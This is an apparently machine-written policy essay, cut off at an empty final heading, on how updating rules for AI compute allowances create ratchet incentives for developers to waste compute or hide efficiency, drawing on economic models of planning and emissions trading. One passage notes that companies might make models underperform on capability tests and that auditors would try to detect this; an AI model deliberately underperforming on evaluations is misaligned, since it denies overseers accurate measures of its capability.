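# The ratchet effect and updating rules for AI compute allowances

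## How a compute allowance works and why its baseline matters

The ratchet effect occurs when people change their behaviour because they expect someone to use their present performance to set their future terms. A factory manager may produce a little less than the factory could, because beating this year's target may raise next year's. A department head may spend what is left of the budget before the year ends, because leaving it unspent may shrink the next one. Economists first studied the problem with Soviet-style planning in mind, but the same reasoning applies outside planned economies.

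AI developers would face the same problem under a compute allowance, which limits how much compute, the computation used to train or run AI systems, a developer may use in a given period. Whoever sets the allowance must decide next year's limit, and the obvious guide is how much compute the developer used this year.

In 2026 AI companies and researchers proposed several ways to pace AI development, which means delaying the arrival of systems of a given capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by the head of the AI company Anthropic (Amodei, 2026), called for limits on the rate of unchecked progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed shifting companies' compute away from research that makes models more capable. Any such limit would need revising as the technology changes, and developers would know that when they decided how much compute to use.

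### Counting compute

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP, the number of calculations in a training run, from FLOPS, the number a chip or cluster of chips can perform each second.

According to a draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sixteen H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) need about a week, or roughly 2,700 chip-hours, to perform 10^22 operations. At the same rate, 10^24 operations would take about 270,000 chip-hours, or a week on about 1,600 chips. Training DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as many operations.

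Chip-hours are the more natural unit for an allowance that covers everything a company does in a year, because the company can log them as its machines run. Larsen and Dean propose that each company record every workload in GPU-hours (GPUs are the processors that do most AI work) and convert the total into "H100-equivalents", because companies own chips of different types and speeds. They give idle compute (spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet switched on) its own category. In their example of a company's accounts, 64% of compute goes to research on capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% sits idle. Independent auditors would check the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research needs such an audit, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work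 on unmonitored compute.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) classes measures like compute allowances as "input limits". He acknowledges that they are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks they look fairly easy to game. The ratchet effect is one way to game them without lying, because a developer can distort its compute use and still report it accurately.

### Level, growth and baseline

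Most of the compute limits that people have written down are limits on its level, meaning that they specify a quantity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would prohibit models trained with more than a threshold amount of compute, and the thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. These thresholds apply to each training run separately, so a developer could still do any number of smaller runs. Existing thresholds in American and European policy are less strict, because crossing one triggers reports and evaluations but doesn't stop the developer from continuing. The Institute for Law & AI describes them as a filter in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. An allowance instead limits the total compute used across all runs. The closest concept in the AI literature is the "FLOP cap" in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic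 Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which limits the number of operations an actor can use in a period of time. The same paper distinguishes this from a "hardware cap", which limits the capacity of the machines an actor may use.

A growth cap limits how far the allowance may rise from one period to the next. It is usually stated as a growth factor, so a factor of 1.25 means that allowances may grow by 25% a year. The cap also needs a baseline, which is the reference from which the regulator calculates the allowance. The baseline might be last year's allowance, the developer's actual use last year, or its use in some fixed year before the scheme began.

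Setting the baseline involves two separate decisions, the choice of a starting baseline and the choice of a rule for updating it. The starting baseline might be each developer's compute use in a past year or an equal share for everyone. This choice matters a great deal to the companies because it divides up a valuable right. A developer that hears of the plan early can inflate its use before the reference year ends, but after that it cannot change its starting baseline by behaving differently. The updating rule is the formula or procedure that uses past information to set the next allowance. If it uses each developer's latest conduct, every year becomes a reference year, and the ratchet effect lasts as long as the scheme does.

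### A developer with 100 units that needs 80

Suppose a developer has an allowance of 100 units of compute this year and needs only 80. It expects to need 110 next year.

Suppose a developer has an allowance of 100 units and needs 80 this year and 110 next year. If next year's allowance will be 100 regardless of this year's use, the developer will stop at 80, because using the other 20 would take chip time and electricity and bring it no benefit. If next year's allowance will equal this year's use, stopping at 80 would leave it 30 units short next year, while using all 100 would leave it only 10 short. It therefore has a reason to use the other 20, perhaps by repeating old experiments or training a model that nobody plans to release.

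The strength of that reason depends on what it costs to burn a unit and what one more unit of allowance next year is worth to the developer after it has paid to run the chips. The second figure is the allowance price. (Where firms may trade allowances, as *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes for AI, it is the market price.) Suppose burning a unit costs $1 million and the allowance price is $3 million. Burning 20 units then costs $20 million now and protects allowance worth $60 million next year, or about $55 million today at an interest rate of 10%, so the developer burns them. If it expected to need only 90 units next year and looked no further ahead, it would burn only ten, because the other ten protected units would be useless to it. If it expected to need 80 again, it would burn none. The waste comes from the prospect of a tight allowance later, so a regulator cannot rule it out because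 there is slack in the system today.

The table shows what the same developer would receive next year under five updating rules. The update weight, λ, is the share of the next baseline that comes from the developer's latest use. At 0 the regulator ignores that use, and at 1 it sets the baseline from that use alone.

| Next year's allowance | Update weight (λ) | If the developer uses 80 | If it uses 100 |
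|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Equals this year's use | 1 | 80 | 100 |
| Halfway between this year's allowance and this year's use | 0.5 | 90 | 100 |
| 25% above this year's allowance | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| 25% above this year's use | 1 | 100 | 125 |

A headline could call both 25% growth on the allowance and 25% growth on use a 25% growth cap, but they affect the developer very differently. If the cap applies to the allowance, the developer gains nothing by burning compute. If it applies to use, each unit burned adds 1.25 units to next year's allowance, and the gain compounds. A developer that used 80 units and then its full allowance every year would get 100, 125 and 156 units over the following three years, while one that burned extra compute to reach 100 at the start would get 125, 156 and 195. The year of restraint leaves the first developer a year behind for as long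 as the cap binds. In this respect, a growth cap on use is harsher than a freeze at last year's use.

### Using too much and holding back

When using more compute leads to a larger future allowance, the ratchet effect takes a use-it-or-lose-it form, in which firms burn compute to protect their baselines. When good performance leads to a harder target, firms instead hold back, which is the form economists know better. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes an enterprise whose current results partly set its future targets, so it must weigh today's reward for doing well against more ambitious targets later. If the firm responds by doing less than it could or by hiding what it can do, the result is concealment.

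Under a compute rule, the performance a developer has reason to hide is often its efficiency. Suppose the developer finds a training method that does with 60 units of compute what used to take 80. If the regulator sets allowances according to what the work requires, disclosing the method would reduce the developer's allowance by 20 units next year, and perhaps in every year after that.

A regulator that wanted to keep its compute cap meaningful would have good reason to keep looking for evidence that developers had become more efficient. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a highly capable system requires, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out, so a cap fixed at the same number of operations becomes looser every year. A cap also would not stop developers from finding such improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*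 catalogues past innovations and estimates that even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or a limit of eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of them.

Measured capability can play the same role. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend minimum shares of their compute on serving outside customers (70%, for example) and on safety research that they publish (25%), and that the government adjust these minimums as it measures how capable the models have become. The group recognises that companies might make their models underperform on the tests, but expects auditors to catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. That seems a reasonable way to detect a rigged test, but it is less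 help against a developer that waits until after the measurement to try a promising idea.

When a factory holds back, output is lost, but a developer that really slows down under a rule meant to slow AI development has done what the regulator hoped for. The harm comes when a developer hides capability or efficiency it already has, because the regulator then sets terms for a weaker developer than the one it faces. If a developer burns the extra 20 units of compute on pointless calculation, it wastes electricity and chip time. But it will probably prefer to run an experiment with some small chance of success, and then a rule meant to slow research has led to more of it.

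The incentive a rule creates depends on what information about a firm affects its next allowance, and in which direction. If higher recorded use raises the allowance, the rule rewards burning spare compute. If higher measured capability or efficiency lowers it, the rule rewards concealment. A single rule can do both. A developer that needs only 80 of its 100 units can burn the other 20 to keep its baseline and hide that 80 were enough. Both incentives weaken when the regulator uses industry-wide figures instead of each firm's own, because one developer among many can shift an industry figure only a little. With only three or four large developers, that shift may still be large enough to be worthwhile.

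### Private information and commitment

The regulator is whoever sets the allowance or target, which could be a government agency, a treaty body or an association of the companies themselves. Much of the economic literature calls it the planner or the principal. The firm is the developer. Private information is what the firm knows and the regulator does not, which here is mainly how much compute the firm's work needs and how much less it could manage with.

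In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole assume that a firm generally knows more about what it can produce than the planner does, and that the planner revises the scheme over time as the firm's performance reveals this information. Audits of compute would close part of this gap in knowledge. From logs like those that Larsen and Dean propose, an auditor could see that a job ran, on which chips and for how many hours. But the firm's own researchers are much better placed to judge whether the experiment was worth running, and that judgement is needed to tell use from waste.

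Commitment is a regulator's binding promise not to revise the terms in light of what it learns. For example, the regulator might publish a fixed schedule of 100 units this year, 125 next year and 156 the year after. If it keeps to the schedule, the developer's actions can't change its future allowances, so the developer has no reason to waste compute or hide an improvement. But the promise is hard to keep. If the developer trained a surprisingly capable model on 60 units in the second year, the regulator would face heavy pressure to cut the third year's allowance. A developer that foresaw this would avoid showing that much progress in the second year.

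Laffont and Tirole (1988) explain why such binding promises are scarce. Contracts cost a lot to write and many contingencies are hard to foresee, so the parties leave some decisions to someone's discretion, and whoever has that discretion can use what the other side has revealed. In AI, for example, the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to update its compute thresholds without full approval from Parliament. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that any training threshold include a way to update it, because new algorithms could make the original number obsolete. These provisions are sensible, but they are close to the opposite of commitment. If a regulator ran individual allowances the same way, developers would have to assume that anything they revealed could be used in the next revision.

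No AI developer appears to have worked under an allowance that a regulator revises year by year, so the evidence on how developers would behave is indirect. Economic theory gives the conditions under which the incentive arises and its likely size. Experiments test whether people respond to it when the stakes are small and the rules are clear. The texts of the 2026 proposals show which updating rules, if any, they would use. Records from other quota and target systems cover firms with real money at risk, but in industries that differ from AI in important ways. These records also need careful reading. The management study *The Ratchet Effect*, which draws on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, includes a model in which the tests common in earlier research can detect a ratchet effect where there is none.

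## Theory: targets and allowances revised by a fixed formula

The ratchet effect is easiest to measure when the regulator revises terms by a published formula and keeps to it. A firm can then calculate how one more unit of output or compute today will change its terms in every later year, and add up the effects. Weitzman did this for a factory with a production target. With a few changes, the same calculation shows how a compute allowance could affect an AI developer.

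### A factory whose target follows its output

Weitzman circulated his model as an MIT working paper in 1979 and published it the following year. In the model, an enterprise plans over many periods with uncertain results, under a fixed rule that uses those results to set later targets.

The factory earns a bonus of b for each unit above its target and loses b for each unit below it. Next year's target equals this year's, plus any increase the planner had already scheduled, plus a share λ of this year's excess.

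Suppose b is $100, λ is 0.3, and the manager is considering producing one more unit. That unit earns $100 now but raises next year's target by 0.3 units, which costs $30. If next year's output stays as planned, it will exceed the higher target by 0.3 units less, so the planner will raise the following year's target by 0.09 units less. The target two years from now will then be 0.21 units higher than it would have been, which costs $21. The losses after that are $14.70, $10.29 and so on, each 30% smaller than the last.

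In symbols, the loss k years from now is bλ(1−λ)^(k−1). Discounted at the interest rate r, all the later losses add up to bλ/(r+λ). Subtracting them from the bonus leaves the rate at which the extra unit really pays:

b − bλ/(r+λ) = b/(1+λ/r)

With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, the later losses are worth $75 today, so the manager behaves as if the bonus were $25. Without discounting, the losses add up to exactly $100. The planner eventually takes back the whole bonus, and the manager gains only from having the money earlier. A more patient manager discounts the later losses less, which makes the problem worse. The effective bonus is $40 at an interest rate of 20% and about $14 at 5%.

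How much output falls depends on costs. The manager raises output until the last unit costs as much, in effort and overtime, as the bonus it earns minus what is lost to higher targets later. If the cost of each extra unit rises in proportion to output, a manager who keeps only a quarter of the bonus produces a quarter as much. If the plant is close to capacity and costs rise steeply, output barely falls. Uncertainty about results doesn't affect the manager's choice, because a bad year shifts the bonus and the target without changing how much one more unit adds to either.

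Other assumptions matter more. The manager must expect to stay. A manager who will leave after two more years escapes the later losses, so the effective bonus is $55, and in the final year it is the full $100. The interest rate must also match the interval between revisions. If the planner applied the same 0.3 every quarter, the relevant interest rate would be about 2.4% and the effective bonus would drop to about $7. The planner must also stick to the formula, which is a strong assumption.

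The same update weight can weaken incentives by very different amounts, depending on whether a raised target stays raised. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) uses a simpler model in Weitzman's style, in which a salesperson's goal depends on the previous period's sales. One more sale raises the next goal but not later ones, so the effective rate is b(1−βλ). With the numbers above, that is $73, compared with $25 when the higher target carries forward. The two formulas agree only when λ is 0 or 1.

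The company they study, a Chilean drinks producer, gives an idea of realistic weights. Where supervisors set the goals themselves, the average weight on last month's performance was 0.62, and 90% of the estimates lay between 0.11 and 1. The company later moved these teams to a formula that takes 25% of last month's sales, 15% and 10% of the two months before, and 50% of the same month a year earlier. The weight on last month looks modest, but the four weights add up to one, so every extra sale raises later goals by a full unit within a year. If commissions were linear and the salesperson discounted at 10% a year, about 5% of the bonus rate would survive. (Commissions there start at about 75% of the goal and stop rising at 125%, so this is only a rough guide.)

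The management survey *The Ratchet Effect* found that targets rise after good performance but that managers then find the next target less difficult, and it rejects the ratchet hypothesis on that ground. Weitzman's formula can produce the same pattern. If a factory becomes permanently able to make ten more units, the target rises by only three in the first year, so the manager faces an easier target than before. Each extra unit produced still raises the next target by 0.3 units. The survey is therefore good evidence that managers don't experience revision as punishment, but weaker evidence that they have no incentive to hold back output.

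### The same sum for a compute allowance

Weitzman's factory wants a low target, while a developer under a compute allowance wants a high allowance. The version below adapts his algebra to compute and is not a published result. Take the rule

A(next) = G × [(1−λ)A + λu]

where A is this year's allowance, u is this year's use and G is the growth factor. A developer with 100 units that uses 80 would get 95 next year if λ is 0.25 and there is no growth. With 25% growth it would get about 119, and if it had used all 100 it would get 125.

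Suppose first that developers can buy and sell allowances at a price p that stays the same every year. One more unit of use today adds λG units to next year's allowance. The year after, the rule keeps a share 1−λ of that addition and multiplies it by G again, and so on. Each added unit is worth p in the year it arrives. Discounting and adding up gives the value of the extra future allowance that one unit of use brings, S:

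S = pλβG / (1 − βG(1−λ))

With no growth, S simplifies to pλ/(r+λ), which is 0.71p when r = 0.1 and λ = 0.25. Weitzman's manager loses the same fraction, λ/(r+λ), of each bonus.

When deciding whether to run a job, the developer has to count the allowance it uses as a cost, since it could have sold that unit for p. In the earlier example, the allowance price is $3 million and the running cost is $1 million, so with fixed baselines a job must be worth at least $4 million to go ahead. With updating and no growth, S is about $2.1 million, which lowers the threshold to $1.9 million. A worthless job still loses money, but the developer now runs a good deal of marginal research that it would have skipped with fixed baselines.

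With growth of 25%, S rises to 1.92p, or about $5.8 million, which is more than the $4 million that a worthless job costs. The developer makes about $1.8 million on each unit it wastes, so it would even buy allowances to waste them.

The table gives S as a multiple of the allowance price at an interest rate of 10%.

| Growth factor (G) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
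| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | no finite sum | 1.92 | 1.32 | 1.14 |

If allowances grow at exactly the interest rate, S equals p whatever the update weight. Using a unit is like depositing it in an account that releases allowances over time. The balance grows by a factor of G each year, while the developer discounts the future at r, so the deposit gains value if G is larger than 1+r. The update weight sets how fast the account releases allowances. A smaller weight keeps more of the deposit in the account for longer, which lowers S when growth is slower than interest and raises S when growth is faster.

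With λ = 0.1 and 25% growth, the sum doesn't converge. Each year the added allowance grows by 12.5% (1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125) while discounting takes off only about 9%, so every year contributes more than the one before. In general, the sum converges only if G(1−λ) is less than 1+r. An infinite S means that the assumptions can't all hold, not that developers would pay any price to burn compute, because no scheme hands out fast-growing allowances forever while each allowance keeps its price.

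If the developer expects the scheme to last only five more years, S is finite again, at 0.59p for λ = 0.1 and 1.06p for λ = 0.25. Over a short horizon, then, the smaller weight is safer after all. Under the larger weight, a worthless job takes all five years to earn back the allowance it consumed, and longer to cover its running cost.

A falling price has much the same effect as slower growth. If p drops by a fixed percentage each year, the formula still holds with G multiplied by the fraction of the price that remains. With 25% growth and a price that falls 20% a year, 1.25 × 0.8 is 1, so S is back to 0.71p. With the same growth, S is 1.10p if the price falls 10% a year and equals p if it falls 12%. A rising price has the opposite effect. Even if allowances don't grow, a worthless job at the costs used above would pay for itself if the price rose by more than about 17% a year.

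The figure of 1.92p also applies to one small developer before others react. If burning paid that well, every developer would bid for allowances, and today's price would rise relative to later prices until burning no longer paid that well.

### Developers that cannot trade

Without trading, a developer that already needs its whole allowance cannot increase its use that year, so the updating rule can raise total use only in years when the developer would otherwise leave some of its allowance unused. Using the spare units is cheap in those years, because the developer cannot sell them and pays only to run the chips.

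The developer again has 100 units and needs 80, with λ = 0.25, no growth, and the same $3 million and $1 million. Each unit left idle lowers next year's allowance by a quarter of a unit. If the developer then uses its full allowance, it is still short that quarter in every year that the allowance is tight. With one tight year, the loss is $0.68 million in today's money, less than the $1 million cost of burning the unit, so the developer leaves it idle. If the allowance is tight for two years, the loss is $1.3 million, and the developer burns the unit.

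If developers could trade allowances and others were short of compute, the developer could sell the same unit for $3 million and would have no reason to waste it. Trading removes the most blatant waste, but it also gives every developer a weaker version of the incentive every year, because each one considers S when deciding whether to use or sell an allowance.

### A fixed total

So far the rule has set one developer's allowance without regard to anyone else's. A regulator may instead fix the industry total in advance and use past conduct only to divide it among developers.

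In a simple example, two developers have 100 units each and need 80 this year and 120 next year. The regulator will divide a fixed total of 200 units next year in proportion to this year's use. If both leave 20 units idle, each gets 100. If one burns its spare 20, it gets 111 and the other gets 89. Burning costs $20 million and brings in about 11 units, worth roughly $30 million today, whatever the other developer does. So both burn their spare units, wasting 40 in total, and each still gets 100. Trading can't prevent this, because neither developer needs the other's spare units this year.

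If the total is scarce from the start, firms have no idle compute to use up, and updating affects the price instead. Economists worked this out for pollution permits. The European Union's emissions trading scheme limits carbon dioxide by issuing tradable allowances. In *Impact of the allowance allocation on prices and efficiency*, Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats (2005) point out that it differed from the American programmes it was modelled on. Most American programmes allocated allowances from a historical baseline for up to thirty years. European governments allocated them for three years and then for five, so firms could expect their baselines to change. Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats warn that this gives firms perverse incentives in how they operate and invest.

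Böhringer and Lange study the problem in a two-period model in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* (discussion paper 2003, journal version 2005). Grandfathering means giving out free allowances based on past conduct. Firms know that what they do in the first period may affect what they receive in the second. The results depend on whether the trading system is open or closed.

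In a small open system, firms trade at a price p set by a larger outside market. Updating does real harm here. For example, a developer with λ = 0.25 and no growth would keep running jobs worth only 0.29p to it after running costs, when it could have sold the allowance abroad for p. The best rule makes second-period allowances independent of what each firm did in the first period.

In a closed system with a fixed total, the price adjusts. Every developer faces the same S, so each uses compute until its least valuable job is worth p − S. Moving compute between developers would therefore produce nothing better, and the fixed total prevents them from using more overall. The journal version concludes that updating by past emissions is cost-effective here, provided that the same allocation rule applies to every firm.

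That condition is hard to meet. If one developer had a fixed baseline and its rival had λ = 0.25, the first would turn down a job worth 0.9p while the second ran one worth 0.3p. Even a uniform rule can fail to meet it if firms discount the future differently. A start-up that discounts at 20% values the extra future allowance at 0.56p, while an established company that discounts at 10% values it at 0.71p, so too much of the compute goes to the established company.

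Rosendahl (2008), in *Incentives and prices in an emissions trading scheme with updating*, starts from the closed system and finds further problems. His price result is the simplest. With updated allocations the allowance price always exceeds the marginal abatement cost, which is what it costs a firm to cut its last tonne of emissions. The compute equivalent is what the least valuable job still running is worth after running costs; call it v. A developer will pay v for an allowance plus whatever the extra future allowance is worth, so p = v + S. With no growth and a steady price this works out as

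p = v(1+λ/r)

The factor is the same as in Weitzman's bonus formula. With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, the price is 3.5 times what the compute is worth. Rosendahl likewise found, in numerical simulations for the working-paper version, *Incentives and quota prices in an emission trading scheme with updating* (2007), that the price would most likely be several times the marginal abatement cost unless the regulator auctioned a significant share of allowances or gave them out as a lump sum. Auctioning half of the allowances would lower the multiple in the compute formula from 3.5 to about 1.6.

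A regulator that took the allowance price as a measure of how badly developers needed compute would therefore be misled. The error becomes more serious if the scheme has a price ceiling, at which the regulator sells extra allowances. A ceiling of $5 million might be meant for emergencies, but with a multiple of 3.5, developers would start buying at it when their marginal compute was worth only $1.4 million. Rosendahl finds that a price cap makes abatement follow a different pattern under updating than under an auction or a lump-sum allocation, so the closed system no longer matches the efficient outcome.

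He reaches the same conclusion about banking and borrowing, which let firms move allowances between years. If developers can bank, they will hold allowances back until the price rises each year by the interest rate. Under fixed baselines, v then also rises by 10% a year, and developers use compute in the years when it is most useful. Under updating with λ = 0.25 and a known final year, v would have to rise by about 47% a year. Building up a baseline is worth most at the start, when developers have many years left to benefit from it, so they would run nearly worthless jobs early and go short of compute near the end. Total compute over the scheme would be the same, but more of it would be used at the start, when a regulator trying to slow AI development would presumably want less.

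Rosendahl also shows that the efficient outcome may be infeasible if marginal abatement costs grow too fast. The compute formula suggests why. If v grows by 5% a year, the price must be more than six times v. As v's growth rate approaches the 10% interest rate, the multiple goes to infinity, because tomorrow's allowances are worth so much that developers want to use more today at any price. An AI industry would reach that limit if an extra chip-hour became 10% more valuable every year under a frozen total. That growth rate isn't an unreasonable assumption for a cap meant to bind more tightly as AI becomes more useful.

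The high price mostly makes up for the free allowances that sellers lose in later years. Suppose a developer has 100 units, uses 80 every year and sells the rest, and v is $1 million. With a fixed baseline it sells 20 units a year at $1 million each forever, which is worth $220 million today. With λ = 0.25 it sells 20 units at $3.5 million each this year, 15 next year and about 11 the year after, as its baseline falls towards its use. That is also worth $220 million. Rosendahl and Storrøsten, in *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, prove more generally that the higher price exactly offsets the shorter period of free allowances. They also find that updating gives firms the same incentives to enter or leave the industry as a fixed baseline does. The exception is a scheme that auctions some allowances, in which the free ones are worth more with a fixed baseline.

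### A total that follows use

This reassurance does not apply when the total is simply the sum of what the formula gives each developer. Suppose the industry has 1,000 units and needs 800 this year, with λ = 0.25 and 25% growth. If developers leave 200 units idle, next year's total is 1,187.5. If they use them up on wasteful work, it is 1,250. Developers can put the extra 62.5 units to productive use, and if they use the whole allowance from then on, the difference grows by 25% a year, to 122 units three years later. Because the gain raises the total limit instead of coming from a rival's allowance, as it would with a fixed total, developers have no reason to object to each other's waste.

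The total can also grow faster than the published rate. If the regulator sells another 100 units at a price ceiling and counts them as use, next year's total is 1,281 units, a rise of 28% instead of the published 25%. Allowances bought from abroad would have the same effect on a national scheme. Because updating also pushes the price up, developers would reach the ceiling sooner and more often, and each time they did, the following year's cap would rise as well.

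A regulator can prevent this kind of growth by publishing each year's total in advance and scaling every developer's formula allowance up or down to fit. Developers would still compete for shares, and in slack years they might still waste compute to defend them, but the waste would no longer raise the industry's cap.

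## Theory: regulators who cannot commit to ignore what they learn

Under a fixed formula like Weitzman's, a firm can work out in advance how each extra unit will affect its later terms. Most regulators have more freedom. They infer what a firm could have done from what it did, then set new terms as they see fit. The firm then has to anticipate what the regulator will infer, and the regulator, knowing this, has to decide how far to trust what it sees. Economists model this as a game in which each side does the best it can given what the other will do, and the regulator updates its beliefs about the firm by the rules of probability.

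### One firm, two possible types

In the model of Freixas and colleagues (circulated in 1983, published in 1985), a firm is either efficient or inefficient. The firm knows its type, but the planner knows only the probability of each. In each of two years, the planner offers a linear scheme, which pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output. The fixed sum can be negative, in which case it works like a quota. The planner makes no promises about the second year's scheme and chooses it after seeing the first year's output.

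In the second year the planner pays just enough to keep an inefficient firm operating. An efficient firm on the same terms makes a profit because it produces more cheaply. If the planner knew the firm was efficient, it would lower the fixed sum until that profit disappeared. The efficient firm can keep the planner uncertain by producing, in the first year, exactly what an inefficient firm would produce. It loses some of its first-year bonus, and it hides its efficiency if that loss is smaller than the profit it protects.

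If the efficient firm always hides its efficiency, the types pool, so both produce the same amount and the planner learns nothing. If it never hides, the types separate and the planner learns which type it faces. If it hides some of the time, low output makes the planner more confident, but not certain, that the firm is inefficient. Freixas and colleagues prove that each first-year bonus leads to only one of these outcomes.

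In their worked example, costs rise with the square of output. Suppose an efficient firm produces twice as much as an inefficient one at any given bonus, the two types are equally likely, and the interest rate is 10%. A unit of output is worth $130 to the planner, but each dollar paid to the firm costs the economy $1.30 because the money is raised through taxes. A planner who knew the firm's type would offer a bonus of $100. A planner who didn't know it, in a relationship lasting a single year, would offer about $93, because a lower bonus leaves less profit with an efficient firm.

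When there is a second year, the efficient firm always hides its efficiency if the first-year bonus is below about $125. It is certain to reveal its efficiency only when the bonus reaches about $135, which is more than the output is worth. The planner does best with a bonus of about $128, at which the efficient firm reveals its efficiency a little over half the time.

Separation is cheaper when the firm cares less about the future. If the firm valued a dollar next year at only 40 cents today, a bonus of $89 would be enough, so the planner could offer its ordinary one-year scheme and learn the firm's type at no extra cost. Separation becomes more expensive as the types get closer in productivity. If the efficient firm were only 10% more productive, the planner would need a bonus of over $300 and would gain very little from the information, so it would let the types pool.

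The planner can also set first-year terms so harsh that only an efficient firm operates. An efficient firm could then hide its type only by producing nothing, which would lose it more than producing a little less, so it has a stronger reason to reveal it. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be the planner's best policy even when it would want both types to operate if the relationship lasted only one year. The inefficient firm then closes, at least for the first year, mainly so that the planner can identify the efficient one.

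### A whole range of types

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) allows the firm's efficiency to lie anywhere in a range, which is more realistic than assuming two kinds of firm. A regulated firm carries out the same kind of project in each of two years. Its cost is an innate cost, which only the firm knows, minus whatever it saves through effort. The regulator sees the final cost, reimburses it and adds a payment that depends on it. After the first year, the regulator writes a new scheme, and the firm may accept it or quit.

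Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-year scheme makes every type reveal itself. Take a firm with an innate cost of $50 million, and suppose the scheme gives it the right reward for revealing this. If it spends what a slightly less efficient firm would spend, it loses almost nothing this year, because it stays close to its best choice. With one plausible cost of effort, the firm loses $500,000 this year if it exaggerates its innate cost by $1 million, but only $5,000 if it exaggerates by $100,000. A regulator who believes the smaller lie will pay the firm next year for about $100,000 of effort that it doesn't need to make, which is worth about $91,000 today. The gain shrinks much more slowly than the loss as the exaggeration gets smaller, so some small exaggeration always leaves the firm better off.

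The regulator could make the scheme steeper, so that even a small exaggeration costs the firm more than $91,000 this year. But then a slightly less efficient firm gains by straining to look more efficient than it is. Next year's terms, written for a better firm, would normally deter it, but it can quit before they apply. Economists call this the "take the money and run" strategy. Throughout the range, any scheme steep enough to stop firms from understating their efficiency rewards others for overstating it and leaving.

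The regulator can still sort firms into broad bands. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Laffont and Tirole (1985), calculates how far apart the bands' costs must be. If the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, the cost levels chosen by firms in different bands must differ by at least the discount factor divided by the curvature of the effort cost, or about $0.91 million in the example above. When the regulator is only slightly unsure about the firm, it can do little better than set one cost target for everyone. The target is hardest on inefficient firms, and the least efficient work harder in the first year than they would if the regulator knew everything about them. Efficient firms put in little effort in the first year and work harder in the second.

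A regulator that could commit would simply work out the best scheme for a single year and offer it in both years. Laffont and Tirole argue that any pair of yearly schemes amounts to a lottery over one-year schemes, and that the regulator does at least as well by offering the average of the two every year. In the second year, the regulator would not use what it had learned about the firm, even where it could use it to the firm's disadvantage. Freixas and colleagues add that a planner can never lose from being able to commit, since it could always promise to do what it would have done anyway.

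They also suggest that planners don't use that power because detailed contracts are costly to write and a new planner may not feel bound by an old one's schemes. *Regulation in a Political Economy* attributes this failure to commit to elections. In its two-year model, governments that must honour their predecessors' contracts still end up renegotiating them. If old contracts don't bind and taxes do some economic damage, something close to the usual ratchet effect appears. Social welfare can be higher in this second case, so a legal rule that binds future governments isn't automatically an improvement.

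### Paying a developer to disclose

Suppose a regulator wants each developer to have enough compute to reach an agreed level of capability every year, and no more. An efficient developer needs 60 units and an inefficient one needs 100. The regulator can't tell them apart, so it gives both 100, which leaves the efficient developer with 40 spare units to use to go beyond the agreed level.

If each spare unit is worth $3 million to the efficient developer after running costs, as in the earlier examples, its secret is worth $120 million a year. If it shows that 60 units are enough, the regulator will cut its allowance to 60 from next year on. At an interest rate of 10%, the present value of that loss is $1.2 billion. The developer would therefore disclose only for a single payment of at least $1.2 billion, whether in money, subsidised chips or relief from some other obligation.

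But an inefficient developer can claim the same payment. It would then get 60 units next year, too few for its work, but it could close, sell itself or move abroad instead. If staying on honest terms is worth $80 million a year more to it than leaving, or $800 million today, it will take the $1.2 billion payment and leave. Any payment that persuades the efficient developer also attracts the inefficient one. The problem is worse in Laffont and Tirole's model, because the regulator leaves the least efficient firm with no surplus, so it loses nothing by leaving.

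The regulator would presumably ask for proof, such as a training run that reaches the agreed level on 60 units. An inefficient developer might manage this once by buying expensive data or training on the outputs of a rival's stronger model. If that cost $500 million, the deception would cost $1.3 billion in all, and a payment between $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion would attract only the efficient developer.

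No payment works if developers are patient enough. At an interest rate of 5%, the secret is worth $2.4 billion and the inefficient developer's stake in staying is worth $1.6 billion. Faking the run costs another $500 million, so the deception costs $2.1 billion, less than the smallest payment that would work. Patience raises the value of the secret, which pays off every year, but not the cost of faking the run, which happens only once.

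A committed regulator could instead pay $120 million in each year that the developer works with 60 units. The total is about the same, but an inefficient developer posing as an efficient one would collect one instalment and then have to leave or make do with 60 units. That deters it as long as the missing 40 units are worth more to it than $120 million a year. Without commitment, the plan fails at the second instalment, because a regulator that has already seen the 60-unit run has no reason to keep paying.

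The committed regulator also has a cheaper option. It could give the inefficient developer only 90 units every year, which would reduce the value of the disguise to 30 units and the yearly payment to $90 million. The regulator would have to keep withholding compute after learning that the developer needs it, and a regulator without commitment would restore the 100 units instead. The efficient developer can foresee this too, so the disguise would again be worth 40 units in every later year.

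### Relationships without an end date

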